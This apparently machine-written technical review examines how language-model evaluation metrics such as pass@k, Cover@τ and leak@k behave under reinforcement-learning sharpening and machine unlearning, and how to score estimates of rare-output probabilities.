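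The scoring method matters most during pretraining, when models often can't yet follow a multiple-choice format. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on 26 small models at successive stages of training. It judged each method by whether its scores rose steadily, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer, not divided by the total for the options, won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics. On three larger models, where accuracy became more useful, it won 63%.

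An undivided probability falls when a model moves probability outside the options, so it would expose Model B. It is still a linear score, so a developer who tuned a model for it could raise it by sharpening the model's distribution. This matters less when developers use it only to track ordinary pretraining, because the training loss is still a proper score.

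## Pass rates before and after reinforcement learning

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, the usual score is pass@1, the average probability that a single sampled answer is correct. This is the linear score again, so a model can raise it by concentrating probability on answers that are already likely. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards optimises pass@1 directly. Since 2025, researchers have argued about how much of the resulting gain comes from this concentration and how much from new ability.

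### One try, many tries and a vote

If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k of its questions. Majority voting also uses k attempts but submits only the most common answer, so nobody has to check which attempts are right.

Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten questions. On six of them, the right answer is its most probable one. On the other four, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sharpening then makes the model always give its most probable answer, so it always solves the first six questions and never solves the other four.

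| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@64 | Majority vote, very many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | nearly 1 | 0.60 |
| Sharpened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Sharpening doubles pass@1 to 0.60, but the base model overtakes the sharpened one at three attempts. Majority voting on the base model's answers also reaches 0.60, without any training.

Because researchers don't know p, they estimate pass@k from a sample of n answers. They count the c right ones and compute the share of all possible sets of k of these answers that contain at least one right answer. If one of four sampled answers is right, half of the possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting p = 1/4 into the formula would give 0.44.

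### The curves cross

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check each answer, for example against a known solution or with software tests. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing directly from the question.

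In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. The models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The tests covered mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about pictures. The trained models had higher pass rates with one attempt, but the base models typically matched them within tens or hundreds of attempts and surpassed them with more. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model's pass rate at 128 attempts was about 9 points higher than the trained model's.

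The gap also changed during training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition problems:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same steps, so most of that gain didn't carry over to new problems.

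The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model missed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model missed. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems also had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without teaching it new ones.

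Not all of their results fit that conclusion. When they compared six training algorithms on MATH500, all six trained models were still 0.2 to 1.2 points ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Where a trained model did fall behind at many attempts, raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap, so lost variety is only part of the explanation.

Newer models can show the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop would equal one problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence by itself.

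### Sharpening without knowing the answers

If RLVR mostly sharpens, then sharpening without any information about which answers are right should also raise pass@1. Several experiments have confirmed this.

One approach trains the model to lower its own entropy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) samples a group of answers, sorts them by meaning, and rewards the model for concentrating its answers on fewer meanings. In the ten-question example, this would turn the base model into the sharpened one, because the training reinforces the most probable answer whether or not it is right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that minimising entropy raised accuracy on mathematics and science tests across several model families. Some of the largest gains came from models that had started near zero because they didn't follow instructions, so part of the improvement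 was in presenting answers properly. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) needed only one unlabelled question, and *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that ten training steps on that question gave larger gains than reinforcement learning with thousands of examples.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used the base model without further training. They sampled from its distribution over whole texts, raised to the power of 4 and rescaled to sum to 1. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution for each token separately. Suppose a model can write only three two-token texts: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of "ab" to 0.47. The equivalent temperature, 0.5, lowers it to 0.31, because it makes "b" more likely as the first token even though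 the probability of "b" is then split between two texts.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible long texts, so the sampler revises a draft instead. It picks a random position, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the change based on the two versions' probabilities. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, programming and science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
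|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and lowering the temperature achieved 67%. Power sampling's outputs also stayed varied. Its pass@k stayed above the base model's until the two met at large k, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off.

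Sharpening explains less of the gain on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling scored 13.8% on AIME 2025, about the same as greedy decoding (13.3%), but on AIME 2024 it scored 9.6% and greedy decoding scored 16.7%. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion.

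They then let the base model write the text, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4%, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Much of the improvement came from the first word: forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised pass@1 to 13.2%. When the decoder started with the same word but used the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, it reached 14.7%. The remaining 3.7 points therefore came from tokens that the base model ranked lower, which sharpening would have made less likely.

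### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@256 can fall even when a model solves some problems it didn't solve before, because a change in the score is gains minus losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tracked the two separately for a 1.5B model, with 256 attempts per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems after GRPO training, but newly solved 5.4%. Some of both the gains and the losses will be luck, because a model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

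In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the losses come from training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 8 has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on it can't raise pass@256 but still concentrates probability. In their experiment with a 7B model, training from the 5th to the 20th epoch raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

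Updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The full method weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k.

| Method | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% / 96.2% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% / 93.0% | 10.8% / 46.7% |
| Weighted by potential gain | 75.6% / 96.6% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

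When every sampled answer is wrong, this training can only lower the probability of those answers, which spreads probability over all other outputs. That could explain some of the rise in pass@256, but hardly the higher pass@1. The AIME result is a gain of three problems out of 30.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to the size of the sampled groups. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time. The problem then contributes no learning signal, while updates on easier problems keep sharpening the model and can eliminate the rare solution. Keeping the model close to its original distribution on such problems improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO.

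Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The proof treats a model as a mixture of fixed strategies, each of which is the only way to solve some problems. Suppose strategy A solves six of ten problems, B solves the other four, and the model uses each half the time. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy can solve another's problems, or if training improves the strategies themselves. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore proved only for this kind of mixture and may not hold for language models in general.

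The effect of longer training is also in dispute. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, divide training into two stages. The expected update to a token is proportional to its current probability, so in the first stage a good token that is already likely becomes more likely, while the probability of a better but rare token barely changes. In the second stage, the likely token dominates and largely determines the average reward, so it gets a negative weight, and the better token gets a positive weight whenever it is sampled. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens only if the rare token leads to correct answers more often than the likely one.

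Consistent with this account, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on puzzles and simulation programs, models made almost no progress for a long time, then suddenly began to solve the training problems. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. One run collapsed when training continued. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that longer training narrowed the set of solved problems, so extra steps alone don't widen it.

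Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is now a standard part of training reasoning models, and such models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Those proofs don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from better base models. But the 2025 experiments, which used models with at most 32 billion parameters, don't establish a limit on what the method can achieve.

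### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

Another reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability, because many attempts will include lucky guesses. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give the example of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts. A program that guessed uniformly among the 30 values would have a pass@1 of 3.3%, but a pass@64 of 89% and a pass@256 of 99.98%.

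Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, though that is very few problems. Guessing also can't explain the crossing in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

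Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

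The trained model had little or no advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could solve correctly within a few tries, and none on Minerva. The results also depend on an 8B language model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and applied three different voting rules, but even small error rates matter with a thousand attempts per problem. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 100 right answers, all reached through flawed reasoning, still has a 63% chance of counting as solved. Such errors would mostly help the base model, so they can't explain why it scored lower, though a judge that rejected sound but untidy solutions could.

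### Raising pass@k by spreading probability

A model can also raise its pass@k by spreading probability across more answers, the opposite of sharpening. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 70% of the answers and always gives its preferred one has a pass@16 of 70%, while a model that picks at random has a pass@16 of 99%. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

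The same thing happens when a model has partial information about the answer. Suppose that, given this information, one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance.

| How often it gives the likelier answer | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.983 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

When a question has two possible answers, sampling each in proportion to its probability of being correct is optimal only for pass@2, which is then a version of the Brier score. Pass@1 is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. As k grows beyond 2, the best share of samples for the likelier answer falls towards one half. If that answer has a 70% chance of being correct, for example, its best share at k = 8 is 53%. A developer can therefore raise either pass@1 or pass@8 by shifting probability between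 the answers, without the model learning anything about which is correct.

The evidence for this exploit comes mostly from constructed cases, apart from base models that benefit from guessing without anyone intending it. The exploit matters more once developers train on pass@k. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) reward sets of attempts instead of single ones. The expected reward for a random set of k answers from a group of N is 1 minus the share of such sets that contain only wrong answers, a formula that *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives for a related method.

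Training on pass@k gives hard problems more weight than training on pass@1 does, because the slope of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, a small improvement on a problem with a 1% success rate raises pass@k about 11 times as much as the same improvement on a problem with a 30% success rate. Walder and Karkhanis found that larger values of k helped models solve more and harder problems, and that lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also aims to carry the benefits over to pass@1, which it describes as more important in practice. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that Walder and Karkhanis's estimators can overstate how much better than average an answer is, and proposes a correction.

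A rise in pass@1 is good evidence that reinforcement learning has done more than spread a model's guesses across more answers, but a rise in pass@k alone is not good evidence of this on problems with few possible answers.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the ten-question example, the base model has a Cover@0.2 of 1 and a Cover@0.5 of 0, while the sharpened model scores 0.6 at both. Averaging Cover@τ evenly over all thresholds τ gives pass@1. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so at large k nearly all the weight falls on thresholds close to zero.

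They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems.

| Method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

PPO and GSPO have almost the same pass@1, but PPO solves more problems occasionally and GSPO solves more of them reliably. KL-Cov, which restrains the updates that most reduce entropy, scores highest on all three measures.

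Cover@τ depends heavily on the threshold. On a four-option test, a random guesser is right 25% of the time and would get a perfect Cover@0.2, so the threshold has to be well above the chance rate. Like accuracy, Cover@τ also jumps at a cut-off, so with a threshold of 80%, a model can gain by raising its success rate on a question from 79% to 81%. Reporting Cover@τ at every threshold makes both problems visible.

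### Users who see one answer

Sharpening helps someone who asks once and reads one answer. In the ten-question example, it doubles the chance of getting a right answer from 30% to 60%. The base model's pass@64 is no use to this person, who would have to find the right answer among 64.

But on the four lost questions, the chance of a right answer falls from 30% to zero, so asking again doesn't help. Disagreement between attempts also no longer helps reveal errors, because when the sharpened model is wrong, it gives the same answer every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found a milder version of this in models that can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. For an 8B model on unfamiliar material, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on.

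The base model has the advantage when software can check the answers, as in programming or formal proof. It needs 3.3 attempts on average to solve each of the ten questions, while the sharpened model never solves four of them. A developer serving users with and without such software could leave the weights unchanged and sharpen only during sampling. Power sampling does this, but Karan and Du estimate that on MATH500 it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster than theirs, with comparable accuracy.

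## Unlearning tests that read only the most likely answer

If developers have trained a model to forget an answer, giving that answer once in 64 attempts may be far too often, even though a right answer that rare is little use to someone who asks once.

Unlearning means training an existing model to lose specified knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous biology, while keeping its other abilities. Retraining from scratch without the material would be more reliable but costs too much for a large model. Many methods instead directly lower the probability of the unwanted answers. For example, negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this much as direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers the probability of rejected answers.

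The usual test takes the model's greedy answer to each question about the forgotten material and compares its wording with the true answer. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) still uses this test, as two standard benchmarks define it. A developer can pass the test by making some other answer slightly more probable than the true one.

### From first place to second

Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.50 and a wrong name 0.40. If training moves 0.06 from the right name to the wrong one, the greedy answer changes and the test records complete forgetting. When sampled, the model still gives the right name 44% of the time, and it has an 82% chance of giving it at least once in three samples.

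More thorough unlearning can leave the same gap. If the right name still has a 2% probability, greedy decoding never outputs it, but the chance that it appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which greedy decoding misses a supposedly forgotten answer only because it avoids the first token. Once sampling produces that token, the model completes the answer with high confidence, so the whole answer is nearly as probable as its first token.

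Comparing the greedy answer's wording with the forgotten answer's causes further errors. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) finds that NPO and similar methods move probability to rewordings of the forgotten answer. These share fewer words with the original but reveal the same fact, so a model can pass the greedy test even when its greedy answer is one of them.

### Limits on the chance of a leak

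Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers and calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next one leaks. If none of n answers leaks, the 95% limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is 0.29% for 1,024 answers.

Their limit for partial leaks is looser. It adds √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the share of answers that leak more than a chosen amount, where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.05, this adds 3.8 percentage points even if nothing leaked. They also give limits for the mean and standard deviation of the leakage.

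"A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models" tests a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leakage rate was above 10%. The true rates may be lower than these limits, though the sampled answers included some correct ones. On a question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, some pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of scores across 1,024 sampled answers.

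For use during development, they suggest a simpler score, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation. This penalises occasional leaks, but it is improper. A model that reveals the whole answer with probability p, and otherwise nothing, scores p + 2√(p(1 − p)). This score is 1.22 at p = 0.3 and 1 at p = 1, so a developer could improve it by making the model leak every time. The problem disappears when p is below 20%, because the score is then below 1.

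Their repair, a form of sharpening, adds one term to NPO that concentrates probability on fewer answers to the forgotten questions and another that preserves variety elsewhere. It also switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident enough. Both steps make the samples resemble the greedy answer, which helps only if that answer is harmless. In their TOFU experiments, strong sharpening reduced the spread of leakage almost to zero.

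### Leakage as the number of samples grows

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, this is pass@k for the forgotten questions. With partial scores, leak@k averages the highest score over all sets of k answers. For example, if four answers score 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the highest score is 1 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so leak@2 is 0.57.

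They drew 200 answers to each question. On TOFU, they had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 of 200 invented authors, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct answer. In the table, "Retrained" is a model that was not trained on those 20 authors.

| Model or method | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Score on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
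| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with sharpening | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The retrained model in the second row can't leak what it never learned, so its 0.622 must come from lucky guesses and errors by the judge. NPO's 0.745 is therefore much less alarming than it looks. NPO removed about 69% of the leakage above the retrained model's level at one sample, and 53% at 128. The sharpened version did slightly worse than plain NPO, although this test used a different model and scoring method from those of Scholten and colleagues.

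An average over single answers doesn't show how leakage is spread across questions. For LoUK, that average is 4.9%. If every question had the same 4.9% chance of leaking, 128 samples would reveal 99.8% of the answers. They actually reveal 60%, so the leakage must be concentrated in some of the questions. LoUK also leaks less than BLUR-NPO at one sample but more at 128. Such reversals were uncommon, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that rankings mostly matched those from greedy decoding. The greedy test may therefore be adequate for choosing between methods even when it badly understates the leakage.

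On MUSE-News, which asks about news articles, the score is the share of the answer's keywords that appear in the output. NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so guessing alone raises leak@k as samples increase, just as it raises pass@k. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal states, also leaked more in free-form answers as samples increased, which is better evidence. A model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice questions, close to chance, but only because NPO had damaged it so much that its free-form answers were gibberish.

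Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of samples, because the model almost always chose its top token. A company can impose that setting on its own service, but not on people who download the model.

### Methods that pass

Two methods in the table come close to passing. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) introduced one of them, partial model collapse, in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. It samples several answers from the model, picks one, favouring those least like the original answer, trains the model on it and repeats. It never trains on the true answers. In the comparison above, the model also lost a good deal of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

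RULE samples from the model during unlearning, finds the answers that still leak and adds them to the material to be forgotten. Its result on TOFU is impressive, but it selects those answers with the same kind of score that the test uses, so an independent judge would be a fairer check. On MUSE-News, its leak@128 was still 0.68 after unlearning, and its score on retained facts fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

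After either method, a model gives the right answer far less often than one that never learned it. This suits a developer who wants the answer never to appear, but is less suitable for one who wants the model to behave as though it had never seen the data. Conspicuously avoiding an answer can also give a clue to what it is. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues found that older methods leak information in this way on multiple-choice questions, and report that their own method does not.

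A model can also retain knowledge without stating it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that information can remain in earlier layers without affecting the final layer's output. In experiments, small decoders trained on the internal states recovered facts that the unlearned models no longer gave as answers. The paper's new method, PARS, penalises this retention. It did better than older methods on most of the tests, but its leak@64 on TOFU was still 73.7%, compared with 84.3% before unlearning. The introduction describes this as a reduction of 82.7%, but the reported results give a reduction of about 13%.

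RMU did slightly better than NPO on ordinary answers, where its score fell from 26.7% to 17.4%, compared with NPO's 18.6%. But it did worse on leak@64, which rose to 96.7% after unlearning. Some newer evaluations test more than the greedy answer. For example, the benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes sampling among its robustness tests.

### How rare is rare enough?

Most people ask a question once or twice, so a low enough probability of the model giving the unlearned answer may be acceptable. How low it must be depends on how many times people ask.

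| Chance of a leak per answer | At least one leak in 10 answers | Expected leaks in a million answers | At least one leak in a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 20,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.01 | 1% |

Only queries about the forgotten fact count toward the risk of a leak. If 100 of a million users each ask about it once, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%.

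A leak also does less harm if nobody can tell that it is correct. Someone who gets 100 different birthdays for a stranger, one of them correct, has learned very little. But an attacker can check a password by trying it, and a dangerous instruction or a copied passage can do harm the first time it appears. In these cases, a developer may reasonably want the probability of a leak to be far below 1 in a million.

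Sampling can't easily confirm that the chance of a leak is below 1 in 100 million, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million answers without a leak.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that one query is enough to estimate how often a model would produce an exact passage, since the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is harder to estimate how often a model would state a fact, because the same fact can be worded in many different ways.

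Importance sampling can help measure how often a model produces a rare unwanted output. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces the output more often, and weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the original model and a 1 in 10 chance under the altered one. In 500 samples, the evaluator expects 50 examples instead of 0.05, and counts each as a thousandth of an example. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce everything the original can, but it will often be too low if some kinds of unwanted output remain rare in the altered model.

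Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method for harmful answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. A model judged the answers, so rare judging errors may account for some of that difference.

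### Scoring the estimates

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) presents a test for finding the best estimator. Each method had to estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice under greedy decoding, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Wu and Hilton got reference values from 4.3 billion prompts and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

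They scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is a proper score, but an estimate of zero makes it infinite, and several methods often returned zero. So they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted these values separately for each method and type of prompt, and tested each token with values fitted to the other tokens.

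Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody could make this correction in practice, because it requires the probabilities that the method is meant to estimate. A method whose estimates are always 100 times too high would get a perfect score with a = 0.01. In the terms used for the Brier score, the correction removes much of the calibration error and leaves mainly resolution. The corrected score is a fair way to compare how much information each method's estimates carry, but it doesn't measure the error in the estimate that a developer would receive.

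Their alternative scores the raw estimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The loss is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away in either direction. The small constant ε keeps it finite at p = 0, and α sets the relative penalty for guessing too low or too high. The table gives the loss for tenfold errors with ε = 0, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

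| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, the paper's own method beat the others on two of three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method called quadratic logit decomposition did better than the paper's method because it tends to overestimate, and overestimates are penalized only lightly at that setting. Importance sampling had come first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but its raw estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens.

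The loss for a single estimate is proper, but rescaling it can remove that property. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2), where q is the event's true probability, to give rare and less rare events equal weight. They argue that this creates no reason to misreport, which is true if the estimator knows q. But suppose q is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The honest estimate is the average, about 1 in 200,000, but at α = 1.5 the report that minimizes the expected loss is 1 in 10 million. At α = 2 the weight is always 1, so the honest estimate minimizes the expected loss.

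These results come from models with one to four layers and prompts made of independently drawn tokens, so they may not hold for large models or ordinary questions. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a 1-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.
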